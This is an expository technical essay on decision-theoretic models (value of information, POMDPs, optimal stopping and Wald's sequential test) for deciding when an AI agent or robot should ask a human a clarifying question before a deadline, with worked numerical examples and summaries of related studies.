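# POMDP and optimal-stopping models of when to ask a human before a deadline

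## The choice between acting, asking and waiting

A person who delegates a task seldom spells out everything it requires. At any moment, the agent carrying it out, whether a program or a robot, can act on its best guess about what the person wants, ask, or wait in case the answer becomes clear without asking. Meanwhile, a deadline approaches or the harm from delay grows. Mathematical models from operations research, statistics, finance and artificial intelligence bear on this choice. They compute the right moment to ask from the agent's uncertainty, the stakes, the penalty for asking and the time left. A question (or query) here means an action that asks a human for information about what the human wants, usually with a penalty that represents the interruption and the time a reply takes.

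The problem has become practical with AI agents that work through long tasks on their own. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that spends thirty actions building the wrong table for a quarterly report because the user meant fiscal quarters and the agent assumed calendar ones. The researchers also ran 300 sessions of office tasks in which a piece of information was missing and a simulated user could supply it. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of sessions, on average 43 percent of the way through the work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. When the missing information concerned the task's goal, questions at that stage came far too late. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the percentages describe only one generation, but they show that an agent that can ask may still do so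 at the wrong time.

### A task with two readings

Suppose an instruction has two readings, A and B. Each corresponds to a candidate reward, which is a possible account of what the human wants, and only one is true. The agent's belief is the set of probabilities it assigns to whatever it cannot observe, here 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. Each question carries a penalty of 3, and the payoffs are as follows.

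| | A is true | B is true |
|---|---|---|
| Finish the task under A | 10 | −20 |
| Finish the task under B | −20 | 10 |
| Leave the task undone | 0 | 0 |

Acting on A now has an expected payoff of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−20) = 1, while acting on B has an expected payoff of −11. Leaving the task undone has a payoff of 0, so an agent with no way to ask should act on A, though the margin is small. The fallback act is what the agent does if no answer has come, and here it is the best guess, A.

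The margin is thin because a mistake loses twice what a success gains. If p is the probability of A, acting on A has an expected payoff of 10p − 20(1 − p), or 30p − 20, which is positive only when p exceeds 2/3. Likewise, acting on B has a positive expected payoff only when p is below 1/3. If p is between 1/3 and 2/3, the agent does best to leave the task alone unless it can learn more.

The agent updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. It multiplies the old probability of each reading by the probability of the evidence if that reading were true, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the human replies in haste and names the true reading only 80 percent of the time. The reply "A" gives 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 for A and 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for B, so after rescaling the belief in A is about 0.90. The reply "B" gives 0.14 for A and 0.24 for B, and the belief in A falls to about 0.37. The agent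 then drops its plan but doesn't act on B, because that would require a probability above 2/3 and B has only 0.63.

### What an answer is worth

Ronald Howard showed how to price this kind of information in his 1966 paper *Information Value Theory*. In his example, a company is bidding for a contract without knowing the lowest rival bid, and a clairvoyant can reveal it. The most the company should pay the clairvoyant is its expected profit if it chooses its bid after learning the rival's, minus its expected profit if it bids without knowing. In a model of asking, the value of an answer is likewise the expected payoff with the answer minus the expected payoff without it, before subtracting the fee for asking.

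In the example, an agent that is certain to learn the true reading will finish the task correctly and earn 10. Without the answer it expects to earn 1, so the answer is worth 9, or 6 after the fee of 3. All of that value comes from cases where the answer changes what the agent does. The answer has a 0.7 probability of confirming A, which changes nothing, and a 0.3 probability of turning a loss of 20 into a gain of 10, which gives 0.3 × 30 = 9.

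This is why uncertainty alone is a poor guide to asking. If a mistake lost 2 instead of 20, the agent would be just as unsure, but the answer would be worth only 0.3 × 12 = 3.6, hardly more than the fee. The value of a reply also depends on its reliability. The hasty human who is right 80 percent of the time brings the expected payoff to 0.56 × 10 − 0.06 × 20 = 4.4, so that reply is worth 3.4, a little above the fee. A reply that is right 53 percent of the time carries some information about the human's wishes, but it is worth nothing because the agent would go ahead with A whatever the reply.

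In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz gave an early proposal that software should reason this way about its users. His test case was LookOut, a program that read incoming email, estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something, and then did nothing, asked the user, or prepared the appointment. Horvitz drew the expected utility of each option as a straight line against that probability. The best option at any probability is the one with the highest line, so the points where the lines cross give two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

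The running example follows the same pattern. A question with a certain answer is worth 10 − 3 = 7 whatever the agent's belief p in A, while acting on A is worth 30p − 20. The two are equal at p = 0.9. For a single, immediate choice, the agent should therefore ask when p is between 0.1 and 0.9, act on A above that range and act on B below it. Leaving the task undone is never the best choice while a question is available, because it is worth 0.

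*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same calculation to large language models. The model states its probabilities over what the user might want, simulates the likely replies to each candidate question, and computes the question's expected gain minus a fixed penalty for asking. It asks the best question if the net value is positive, and otherwise acts. The paper compares this method with rules such as "ask until confidence reaches 90 percent", tuned separately for each task and penalty. In a guessing game that mixed low and high stakes, played by Gemini 2.5 Flash, the method scored 5.01 with a penalty of 0.05 per question, against 3.65 for the best tuned rule. With a penalty of 0.20 it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked scored 0. With correct probabilities, the method could not do worse on average than never asking, because it asks only when the expected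 gain exceeds the penalty. The likely cause of the low score is the model's estimates of its own uncertainty, which Dong and colleagues found were poorly calibrated on medical diagnosis, the high-stakes half of the game.

### Putting time into the model

The calculation so far does not model time. It determines whether a question is worth asking now, and an agent can repeat it after every reply, but it never includes the option of asking later.

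A Markov decision process is the standard way to model choices made over time. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) defines it by a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and the reward for each action in each state. "Markov" means that what happens next depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, and the agent looks for one that maximises the expected sum of rewards.

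Unlike an agent in an ordinary Markov decision process, an agent with an ambiguous instruction doesn't fully know what state it is in, because part of the state is what the person meant. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, covers this case by adding a set of observations and the probability of each one given the action and the resulting state. In the running example, the hidden part of the state is the true reading of the instruction, the visible part is the number of periods left, and a reply is an observation. Kaelbling and colleagues explain that this stays manageable in principle because the agent's belief about the state, updated by Bayes' rule, summarises the whole history. The agent can therefore plan over beliefs as if they were states, working back from the last period. A question needs no special treatment in a POMDP, because it is an ordinary action that brings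 information and uses up time, as most other actions do to some degree.

Some of these problems are simpler because the only decision is when to stop. Thomas Ferguson's *Optimal Stopping and Applications* describes the general problem as choosing when to take a given action, based on random quantities observed one after another, to maximise an expected payoff or minimise an expected cost. The theory grew out of Abraham Wald's work on statistical tests that end as soon as there is enough evidence. For an agent that can ask a human several questions, stopping means asking no more and committing to an act. The continuation region is the set of beliefs at which gathering more information is better than deciding now. For an agent that has not yet asked anything, the decision may instead be when to ask the first question.

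### Three kinds of time pressure

A hard deadline is a known time after which acting no longer earns its payoff, so the best policy depends on how many periods remain. An agent on its last step gains nothing from information it could only use later. With the same belief, it may therefore do best to ask early on but to act or give up near the end.

With a stochastic deadline, the agent knows only the probability distribution of the date. The client may cancel tomorrow or next month. If the chance of cancellation is the same in every period, an agent that is still waiting always faces the same prospects, so its policy does not depend on how much time has passed.

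The third kind of pressure penalizes lateness itself, through either a delay cost or a discount factor. A delay cost is a loss for each period in which the task stays unfinished. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) uses one in its model of several AI agents that share a single human, and sets it higher for more urgent tasks. A discount factor is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a payoff for each period of postponement. At a factor of 0.9, a payoff of 10 in the next period counts as 9 today. Discounting shrinks future losses as well as future gains, so a loss of 20 from a mistake counts as only 18 if the mistake happens a period later. A delay cost leaves those gains and losses unchanged and subtracts a separate amount for the delay.

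Discounting can be equivalent to a random deadline. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a discounted sum of rewards equals the expected undiscounted sum when the process has a fixed chance of ending at each step. For example, a discount factor of 0.9 corresponds to a 10 percent chance per period that the task ends and yields no further reward. If the chance of cancellation rises each week, no single discount factor can reproduce it.

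### Asking now, later or never

In the running example, asking now yields 7 and never asking yields 1. These two numbers aren't enough to show that the agent should ask now, because they leave out every plan in which the agent asks later. Economists found the same gap in the theory of investment. *The Value of Waiting to Invest* (McDonald and Siegel, 1982) considers a firm that can pay a fixed cost for a project whose value changes randomly, and that cannot undo the decision. The textbook rule was to invest if the benefits exceed the cost. McDonald and Siegel argued that the firm must compare investing today with investing at every possible later time, since it can invest only once. In one of their cases, the project's value has no expected growth, and its yearly variance and the interest rate are both 0.02. Even when investing today would earn nothing, the option to invest later is worth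 25 cents per dollar of cost, and by their formula the firm should wait until the benefits are double the cost.

A question is like such an investment because the agent cannot take back the interruption. Suppose that replies come at once, and that by the next period there is an even chance that the agent will learn which reading is right without asking, for example from a forwarded email. If nothing turns up, its belief stays the same. An agent that waits one period and then asks only if necessary can expect 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 7 = 8.5. That is more than the 7 from asking now, although asking now is still better than never asking by 6.

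Time pressure can make asking now better than waiting. In each of the following cases, asking now is worth 7 and never asking is worth 1, but the value of waiting changes. With a delay penalty of 1 per period, waiting is worth 7.5 and remains the better plan; with a penalty of 2, it is worth 6.5 and the agent should ask at once. A discount factor of 0.8, or a one-in-five chance that the task lapses overnight, lowers the value of waiting to 6.8. If the next period is the last and leaves time to act but not to ask, an agent that waits in vain must act on its guess, so waiting is worth only 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5.

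That comparison is enough when nothing new can arrive in the meantime, the penalty for asking won't fall, the answer won't become more useful, and delay carries any penalty at all. Under those conditions, a question worth asking is worth asking immediately. Real tasks often break these conditions, which can favor asking either earlier or later. Wang and colleagues show that an agent with other work to do can be better off asking sooner, because the human may reply while the agent does that work. Two agents with the same belief, stakes and penalty for asking can therefore be right to ask at different times.

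## Asking as an action in a planning problem with hidden information

Comparing a question now with a question one period later took a single line of arithmetic. With ten periods and several possible questions, an agent has to compare every plan of the form "ask, ask again if the reply is B, and otherwise finish the task". If the problem is modelled as a POMDP, the agent can compare these plans by working back from the last period, and the solution includes the best time to ask.

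### The parts of the model

The state has four parts. The physical situation, x, is everything about the task that the agent can see, such as which files exist or where a robot is standing. The true candidate reward, θ, is the part it can't see. The other two parts are n, the number of periods left before the deadline, and k, the number of questions the human will still accept.

Because only θ is hidden, the belief only has to cover the candidate rewards. In the running example, the belief is a single number, the probability that reading A is correct, no matter how many periods and questions remain.

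The actions are task actions and questions. A task action can change the physical situation, uses one period, and earns a payoff that depends on θ. A question does not change x or θ, but it lowers k by one and incurs the fee c. The observations are the human's answers. For every question q and answer o, the model requires P(o | θ, q), the probability that the human gives that answer if θ is the true reward. In the example, this probability is 0.8 for the true reading and 0.2 for the other.

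After answer o to question q, Bayes' rule turns the belief b into a new belief b′:

b′(θ) = P(o | θ, q) × b(θ) / P(o | b, q)

The denominator is the overall probability of that answer, the sum of P(o | θ, q) × b(θ) over all candidate rewards.

Now let V(x, b, n, k) be the highest expected payoff the agent can still obtain. It is 0 once the task is over or no periods are left. Before then, it is the larger of these two quantities:

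- for the best task action a: R(x, b, a) + Σ P(x′ | x, a) × V(x′, b, n − 1, k), summed over the next situations x′
- for the best question q, if k is above 0: −c + Σ P(o | b, q) × V(x, b′, n, k − 1), summed over the answers o

Here R(x, b, a) is the immediate payoff of a, averaged over the belief. This is a Bellman equation. Every value on the right has fewer periods or fewer questions left than the one on the left, so the agent can compute the values backward from the end. Kaelbling and colleagues give the general form, in which any action may bring an observation. The version here assumes that only questions reveal anything about θ, answers come immediately, and payoffs are not discounted.

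### One question, then two

In the running example, the hasty human is right 80 percent of the time, and we assume that each reply is independent of the others. Any task action ends the task. With no questions left, the task is worth 1, the expected payoff from acting on A.

If the agent asks one question, it hears "A" with probability 0.62, and acting on A is then worth 7.10. It hears "B" with probability 0.38, and its best choice is then to leave the task undone, which is worth 0. After the fee of 3, the question is worth 0.62 × 7.10 + 0.38 × 0 − 3 = 1.4.

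To value two questions, the agent first needs to know what each belief is worth with one question still in hand.

| Belief in A | Questions left | Act on A | Act on B | Leave undone | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.903, after "A" | 1 | 7.10 | −17.10 | 0 | 4.10 |
| 0.368, after "B" | 1 | −8.95 | −1.05 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.7, at the start | 1 | 1 | −11 | 0 | 1.40 |
| 0.7, at the start | 2 | 1 | −11 | 0 | 1.78 |

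After a reply of "A", the agent should act. A second reply of "B" would only bring its belief back to 0.7, where acting on A is still the best choice. No second reply could change what the agent does, so asking again would only lose it the fee of 3.

If the first reply is "B", the agent should ask again. A second reply of "A", with probability 0.42, returns the belief to 0.7, where acting on A is worth 1. A second "B", with probability 0.58, lowers the belief to 0.127, where acting on B is worth 6.18. The expected value of asking again is therefore 4, or 1 after the fee, while stopping earns 0. With up to two questions available, the expected value from the start is 0.62 × 7.10 + 0.38 × 1.00 − 3 = 1.78.

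Most of that value comes from being able to stop after the first reply. If the agent had to send both questions together, it would choose the same acts, because it acts on B only after two replies of "B", but it would always pay 6 in fees. Its expected payoff would be −0.08, worse than never asking. Asking one at a time saves the second fee in 62 percent of cases, which accounts for the whole difference of 0.62 × 3 = 1.86. A third question would raise the value only to 1.84.

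The calculation also depends on the second reply providing new evidence. If the human misread the question and would misread it the same way again, the second reply repeats the first, and two questions are worth no more than one.

Kaelbling and colleagues call a complete conditional plan of this kind a policy tree. The expected payoff of a fixed tree is a straight line when plotted against the belief. For example, "Ask once, act on A if the reply is A, otherwise leave it undone" is worth 12p − 7, or 1.4 at p = 0.7. The value of the best policy is the highest of these lines at each belief, as in Horvitz's diagram for a single choice. The number of possible trees grows so quickly with the number of steps that exact solutions are practical only for small problems.

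### Why the counters belong in the state

A slightly more confident agent has a belief of 0.73 in A, and acting at once is worth 1.90. Asking is worth 1.76 with one question left and 2.12 with two, so the agent should act in the first case and ask in the second. Only the number of questions left differs between the cases, so a policy based on belief alone would choose the wrong action in one of them.

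If each question also takes up a period, the number of periods left has the same effect. With three periods left, the agent can ask two questions and still act, but with two it can ask only one. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (2017) describes a learning agent that doesn't observe how much time is left. The agent can't distinguish states that differ only in the time left, so it in effect treats a fixed deadline as a random one.

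Kaelbling and colleagues show that the best action can change sharply near the end. In their tiger problem, an agent faces two doors, one hiding a reward of 10 and the other a tiger, which gives a reward of −100. It can open a door or listen, which gives a reward of −1 and points to the correct side 85 percent of the time. Opening a door resets the problem and places the tiger behind a random door. With one step left, the agent opens a door if it is at least 90 percent sure where the tiger is. With two steps left, it listens whatever it believes, because opening a door would leave it ignorant of the tiger's location on the last step. With four steps left, opening a door immediately is again best for some beliefs. The reset causes this pattern, so it wouldn't carry over to a task the agent completes only once.

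### Looking only one question ahead

Many recent systems avoid the full recursion by comparing acting now with asking one question and then acting. *MIGU* (2026) presents a method for robots that follow ambiguous instructions, and describes the robot's choice between acting and asking as equivalent to a one-step POMDP. The robot keeps enough of the most likely interpretations to cover 90 percent of its belief, then compares carrying out the most likely one with asking a yes-or-no question about an attribute such as colour or position.

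*When Should a Failing Robot Ask?* (Pathak and Krishna, 2026) applies a one-question rule to a simulated robot that has just failed at a task. The penalty is 1 for a correct repair and 3 for a question, and a wrong repair adds 10. The simulated human names the true cause 80 percent of the time, gives no useful reply 15 percent of the time and is wrong 5 percent of the time. The robot should ask if the chance that its own diagnosis is correct is below 0.59. That threshold falls to 0.24 if the penalty for a question is 6, and if the penalty is 10, the robot should never ask.

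The six open vision-language models that Pathak and Krishna tested, each with 7 to 16 billion parameters, didn't behave this way. They asked just as often when the penalty for asking changed fourfold. After one answer, the models that asked identified the cause 70 to 81 percent of the time, whereas on their own they had done no better than always guessing the most common cause.

Language makes the full problem harder, because nobody can list every intention a user might have. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) treat the user's intent as the hidden state of a POMDP and approximate the belief with a few weighted guesses written by a language model. Their system, REVOIR, chooses between asking and acting much as the method of Dong and colleagues does. In simulated household cooking with hidden preferences,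 it satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model fine-tuned to ask, and it asked about a fifth as many questions as that model.

In a question-answering task, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the simulated user correct a wrong answer. REVOIR then asked fewer questions, because a first attempt could draw out the same information as a question. Acting on a guess can replace asking when mistakes do little harm, but it is a poor way to find out what someone wants when mistakes are hard to undo.

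Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list the one-step estimate as a limitation, and the running example shows what it can miss. If the fee rises from 3 to 3.5, a single question is worth 0.9, less than the 1 from acting at once, so an agent that looks one question ahead never asks. An agent that plans for a possible second question values asking at 4.4 + 0.38 × 0.5 − 3.5 = 1.09, so it asks. It gains only 0.09 over acting at once, and at a fee of 3 both agents would ask. One-step rules fail mainly when the first answer is worth about as much as its fee and a second could still rescue the task.

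### An oracle that reveals the exact state

The running example has one hidden fact and unreliable replies. *Oracular Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Armstrong-Crews and Veloso, 2007) studies nearly the opposite case. At each step, the agent either takes a task action, which gives it no observation, or consults an oracle, which reveals the exact state for a fixed penalty. The oracle is either a human or a very accurate sensor, and the agent can consult it in any state.

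Separating the two kinds of action makes planning much easier. Armstrong-Crews and Veloso solved an example with hundreds of thousands of combinations of states and actions. Their method computes the best policy for an agent that can always see the state, then uses it to weigh the value of consulting the oracle against the value of acting. In a follow-up, *An approximate algorithm for solving oracular POMDPs* (2008), they conceded that this shortcut rarely finds the best policy. They added a search over future steps, which can come as close to the best policy as desired given enough computing time.

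An oracle would make the running example trivial because the true reading never changes, so one exact answer would settle it. The oracular model is more useful when the hidden state keeps changing, as a robot's position does when its wheels slip. Uncertainty then grows after each consultation, and the agent has to decide when to ask again.

Asking in this model takes the place of a task action, and losing that step can matter as much as the fee. Suppose the running example has a discount factor of 0.9 and asking takes a step. One question is then worth 0.9 × 4.4 − 3 = 0.96, which is less than the 1 from acting at once, so the agent should act. If it can ask and act in the same step, the question is worth 1.4 and it should ask. In *Online Planning in POMDPs with State-Requests*, Avalos, Bargiacchi and colleagues (2024) use the same-step version and note that discounting makes the two versions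 different problems. They also show that the option of asking later can change the best task action now. The best action for an agent that plans to ask right afterwards may be a mistake both for an agent that always sees the state and for one that never can.

In *Reinforcement Learning with State Observation Costs* (2021), Nam, Fleming and Brunskill let an agent choose, with each action, whether to pay a fee to see the resulting state. One motivating case is a doctor in intensive care deciding whether another blood test is worth its cost. The agent doesn't know in advance how its actions affect the world, so one of the paper's algorithms pays to see every state for a fixed number of episodes, estimates those effects, and only then plans when to look. This works because every paid observation is exact, whereas a person who is right 80 percent of the time would sometimes give the agent the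 wrong state.

Reisinger and Tam (2023), in *Markov decision processes with observation costs*, assume that the agent can change its action only when it observes the state, which carries a penalty. Its belief about the current state then depends only on the last state it observed, the action it chose then, and the time since. This elapsed time is separate from the counter n, which counts down to the deadline. An agent asking about a fixed instruction needs only n. If the human's wishes can change during a long project, the agent also needs the time since the last answer, because an answer becomes weaker evidence as it ages.

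### People who are absent or mistaken

Rosenthal, Veloso and Dey (2011), in *Learning Accuracy and Availability of Humans Who Help Mobile Robots*, replaced the oracle with the occupants of an office building. A robot that is unsure of its location can ask the person in the nearest office. Each person has an availability, the probability of replying, and an accuracy, the probability that a reply is correct. The robot is penalized for asking only if it gets a reply, on the reasoning that someone who doesn't respond wasn't bothered.

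The assumption about whether the fee applies when the human stays silent has a large effect on when the agent should ask. Suppose the human in the running example replies with probability α, and the agent acts on A if no reply comes. If the fee applies only when the human replies, one question is worth 1.4α + (1 − α), or 1 + 0.4α, so asking is better than acting at once for any α above 0. If the fee of 3 applies either way, the question is worth 4.4α + (1 − α) − 3, which exceeds the value of acting at once, 1, only when α is above 0.88. An unanswered email may bother the human very little, but a message that interrupts them does harm even if they decline to answer.

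Rosenthal and colleagues also differ from the worked example in assuming that asking the same person again brings the same response. If nobody answers, their robot therefore takes its best action other than asking. Under that assumption, the agent in the example would gain nothing from its second question unless it could ask someone else.

The robot doesn't know people's availability and accuracy in advance, so it estimates them while it works. Because it asks when it is unsure where it is, it may not know which person failed to answer. It therefore spreads each response, or lack of one, over the possible locations in proportion to its belief. In a five-state simulation with two people, it estimated their availabilities at 67 and 41 percent after 5,000 runs, when the true values were 70 and 40 percent.

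However, the robot lost reward while learning. It averaged 3.02 per run, compared with 5.58 for a robot that knew the true values from the start. Given the simulation's probabilities and rewards, the expected reward for a robot that never asked was 0.75 × 10 − 0.25 × 10 = 5. Over that many runs, the robot therefore lost more by experimenting than it could gain from knowing whom to ask. That knowledge is likely to be more useful in a real building, with many offices and a choice of routes. Using availability data from a study of 78 offices, Rosenthal and colleagues computed a policy for one part of their building, and it sent the robot on a longer route past people who were more likely to be there.

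### A helper of unknown reliability

Rosenthal's robot estimates each helper's reliability and recomputes its policy when the estimates change. *Learning to Trust* (Asmar and Kochenderfer, 2025) includes reliability in the hidden state, so the agent can reason in advance about what it will learn about the helper from a reply.

The helper in their model suggests an action, and a number λ controls how strongly it favours good ones. The probability of suggesting an action is proportional to e raised to the power λ times that action's value. If three actions are worth 5, 4 and 3, a helper with λ = 0 suggests each a third of the time. With λ = 1 it suggests the best action 67 percent of the time, and with λ = 5 almost always. The agent holds a belief over five possible values of λ (0, 1, 2, 5 and 10) together with its belief about the world, and it updates both after each suggestion. One version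 of the agent assumes that λ never changes, and another assumes a 5 percent chance that it changes at every step.

The agent can wait for suggestions or request one with an ask action. Asmar and Kochenderfer limit requests in two ways, with a penalty for asking and a counter of requests left. The counter is part of the visible state, like k above, so it makes planning only slightly harder. To predict what a helper would suggest, they first solve the problem without the ask action and use the resulting action values.

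They tested the ask action in Tag, a simulated chase on a grid. Asking takes one step, during which the agent stays still while its target keeps moving. The results below are averages per chase from 10,000 simulations of 15 chases each, with no limit on requests. An agent that never asked scored −10.77.

| True λ of the helper | Adaptive agent: score | Adaptive agent: requests | Agent that assumes λ = 5: score | Agent that assumes λ = 5: requests |
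|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −11.28 | 0.33 | −15.01 | 21.57 |
| 1 | −11.01 | 5.29 | −11.74 | 9.17 |
| 2 | −9.13 | 4.53 | −9.41 | 5.73 |
| 5 | −7.36 | 3.22 | −7.34 | 3.53 |
| 10 | −7.06 | 3.01 | −7.05 | 3.19 |

The adaptive agent here is the version that assumes a constant λ. With a good helper, it did as well as an agent that trusted the helper from the start. With a random helper, it soon stopped asking and scored only about half a point less than an agent that never asked, while the trusting agent made more than 21 useless requests per chase. The adaptive agent handled a mediocre helper (λ = 1) less well, asking more than five times per chase and still scoring slightly worse than an agent that never asked.

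The version that allows for changes in λ kept checking a random helper, making 5.75 requests per chase and scoring −12.64. It adapts faster when a helper gets better or worse, but does worse when the helper stays the same. After about 33 steps without new suggestions, roughly the length of one chase, it has lost most of its information about the helper.

In RockSample, a simulated robot collects valuable rocks and leaves the map, with a penalty of 1 for each request. Neither adaptive agent made any requests, even when the helper was excellent. At λ = 10, an agent that assumed λ = 5 asked 2.65 times per trial and scored 11.8, while an agent that never asked scored 10.2. Asmar and Kochenderfer think not asking was rational for the adaptive agents, given the penalty and the agents' initial beliefs, and they may well be right. But an agent that never asks gets no evidence about its helper, so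 it may never correct a low estimate of the helper's quality.

The running example has the same trap. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that the human is right 80 percent of the time or is guessing. For a single question, this is equivalent to a human who is right 65 percent of the time, so asking is worth 2.45 − 3 = −0.55. The agent acts on A without asking, so even if the human is right 80 percent of the time, it never finds out. An agent that expects many more tasks from the same person could justify asking at a loss early on, because what it learns about that person would help later.

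Asmar and Kochenderfer also limited the agents to one request per chase in Tag. The agents then did only modestly better than an agent that never asked. When the helper's quality dropped partway through, the adaptive agents scored worse than the agent that never asked, though the version that allows for such changes recovered faster.

This approach requires a model of how the human's replies depend on the hidden state. Jiang, Paris and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When a Robot Should Ask For Help*, start from a POMDP in which the operator's expertise and usefulness are hidden, but train a neural network to choose between continuing and asking. Using data from 134 episodes of robots exploring simulated tunnels, they train it to predict how much progress the robot would make alone and how much with help. In simulations and a study with a physical robot, the learned policy explored more efficiently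 and raised fewer unnecessary alerts. But the researchers still had to define what counts as a good request. They gave a reward of 1 to a robot that asks, gets no help and stays stuck, because they judged that it was right to ask.

### What immediate answers leave out

In the models with an explicit belief, a reply either arrives before the agent's next decision or never arrives, but people often take an hour to answer. The simplest fix is to add the wait to the query cost, as *MIGU* allows. In Wang and colleagues' model, the human takes 1/a periods to answer on average and each period of waiting costs w, so the expected wait adds w/a to the query cost.

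This works if every period of waiting costs the same, the agent has nothing else to do, and no deadline can pass while it waits. With a hard deadline, the average wait isn't enough to decide whether to ask. Suppose five periods remain. One human always answers in four, and another is equally likely to answer in one or in seven, so both take four on average. In the running example, with no delay cost and the fee due when the agent asks, asking the first human is still worth 1.4. The second human misses the deadline half the time, so asking them is worth 0.5 × 4.4 + 0.5 × 1 − 3 = −0.3, and the agent should act without asking.

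A larger fee also can't represent what the agent does while it waits. The agent might carry on with parts of the task that both readings share, start on its best guess, or stop. Planning for this requires a state that also records whether a question is outstanding and for how long, and a policy that specifies what to do until the reply arrives.

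## Wald's sequential test applied to repeated questions

Suppose that replies arrive immediately, there is no deadline, and the agent can only repeat the same question or stop and act. Planning then reduces to a problem that Wald posed in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), in which a statistician takes samples one at a time to decide between two hypotheses. For an agent with an ambiguous instruction, the hypotheses are the two candidate rewards and the samples are the human's replies. Alan Turing independently developed an equivalent method in the same decade (Ebihara, Miyagawa et al., 2020, *Sequential Density Ratio Estimation for Simultaneous Optimization of Speed and Accuracy*).

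### Counting the lead

The likelihood ratio of a reply is its probability if A is true divided by its probability if B is true. In the running example, where replies are right 80 percent of the time, the reply "A" has a ratio of 0.8/0.2 = 4 and the reply "B" has a ratio of 1/4. If the replies are independent, their ratios multiply, so the logarithms add. Wald's sequential probability ratio test keeps a running total of these logarithms and stops as soon as the total reaches a lower or an upper limit.

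Each "A" reply adds log 4 to the total and each "B" reply subtracts log 4, so the total depends only on the number of "A" replies minus the number of "B" replies. The test amounts to asking until one reading is ahead by some number k.

By Bayes' rule, a lead of k multiplies the odds on the leading reading by 4 to the power k. From an even prior, a lead of two gives odds of 16 to 1, or a 1/17 (5.9 percent) chance of error. A lead of three gives 64 to 1, or a 1/65 (1.5 percent) chance of error. A lead of two gives the same odds whether the replies are two to none or twelve to ten. The agent also doesn't need to correct the odds for having chosen when to stop. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, explains that the stopping rule only multiplies the likelihood by a factor that is the same for every hypothesis.

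The average number of questions for a lead of two follows from taking the replies in pairs. Both replies in a pair are right with probability 0.64 and both are wrong with probability 0.04, and the agent stops in either case. Otherwise the two replies cancel and the agent starts again. It therefore needs 1/0.68 = 1.47 pairs on average, or 2.94 questions.

The average number of questions needed to reach a lead of three can be found with a more general method, Wald's identity, under which the average total at stopping equals the average number of samples times the average gain per sample. Each reply moves the lead towards the truth by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average. At stopping, the lead is 3 in the right direction with probability 64/65 and 3 in the wrong direction with probability 1/65, so its average is 3 × 63/65 = 2.91 towards the truth. Dividing by 0.6 gives an average of 4.85 questions. The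 same calculation for a lead of two gives 2 × (15/17)/0.6 = 2.94, as before.

An agent that fixes the number of questions in advance and follows the majority needs five questions to reduce its error rate to 5.8 percent, and eleven to reduce it below 1.5 percent. Stopping early avoids questions that would only have confirmed a clear answer. This reduces the average number of questions, but an agent that waits until one answer leads by two will still need six or more about one time in ten.

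### Wald's limits and the optimality theorem

Usually one starts from the errors one can tolerate and works out the limits. Let ε_A be the chance of acting on A when B is true, and ε_B the chance of acting on B when A is true. Wald's approximations for the limits on the likelihood ratio are:

- upper limit U = (1 − ε_B)/ε_A, where the agent stops and acts on A
- lower limit L = ε_B/(1 − ε_A), where it stops and acts on B

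The value of U comes from the sequences of replies that end with the agent acting on A. Each is at least U times as probable if A is true as if B is true, so summing over all of them gives 1 − ε_B ≥ U × ε_A. The approximation treats this as an equality, which ignores any overshoot past the limit. *The sequential probability ratio test* (2003), a set of MIT lecture notes, shows that the equality is exact when each sample's ratio is either t or 1/t and the limits are whole powers of t. In the running example, t = 4 and errors of 1/17 give U = 16 = 4², a lead of exactly two.

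For errors of 5 percent, the formulas give limits of 19 and 1/19. A lead of two reaches only 16, so the agent must wait for a lead of three, and its actual error is 1.5 percent. The average number of questions is 4.85, but dividing the average total at stopping, taken at the limits, by the average gain per reply gives only 0.9 × log 19 / 0.83 = 3.2. Wald's approximations work well with many weak samples but badly with a few informative answers, which is what people usually provide.

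The 0.83 in that calculation is 0.6 × log 4, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average amount by which one reply raises the log-likelihood ratio in favour of the truth. When the tolerated error ε is very small, the average number of samples approaches log(1/ε) divided by this divergence, as Roda-Salichs, Gasbarri and colleagues (2025) set out in *Sequential analysis in a continuous spin-noise quantum sensor*. Each fourfold cut in the error therefore takes about 1.67 more questions.

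Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that any test whose two error probabilities are no larger than those of Wald's test needs at least as many samples on average, whether A or B is true. Such a test therefore cannot save samples under one hypothesis by using more under the other. The theorem requires independent samples from one unchanging distribution and two hypotheses that each specify that distribution completely.

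*Proof of optimality of the SPRT* (2003), from the same MIT course, uses fees and prior beliefs to prove the theorem, although the theorem itself involves neither. For any pair of limits, some combination of fee, losses and prior gives Wald's test the lowest expected total loss, and the prior can be as close to certainty as one likes. A rival test that makes no more errors therefore can't use fewer samples on average under that prior. If the prior puts almost all its probability on B, nearly all the fees arise in cases where B is true, so the rival can't use fewer samples on average in those cases. A prior that puts almost all its probability on A gives the same result for cases where A is true.

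### A fee for every question

An agent usually knows the stakes of its decision and the fee for each question, rather than a target error rate. *Bayes and Minimax Solutions of Sequential Decision Problems* (Blackwell, Arrow and Girshick, 1949) solves this form of the problem. At each stage, the decision maker either takes a final action or pays for another sample. The paper gives explicit solutions for two actions, random sampling and a cost proportional to the number of samples. The best policy is to keep asking while the belief lies between two fixed thresholds.

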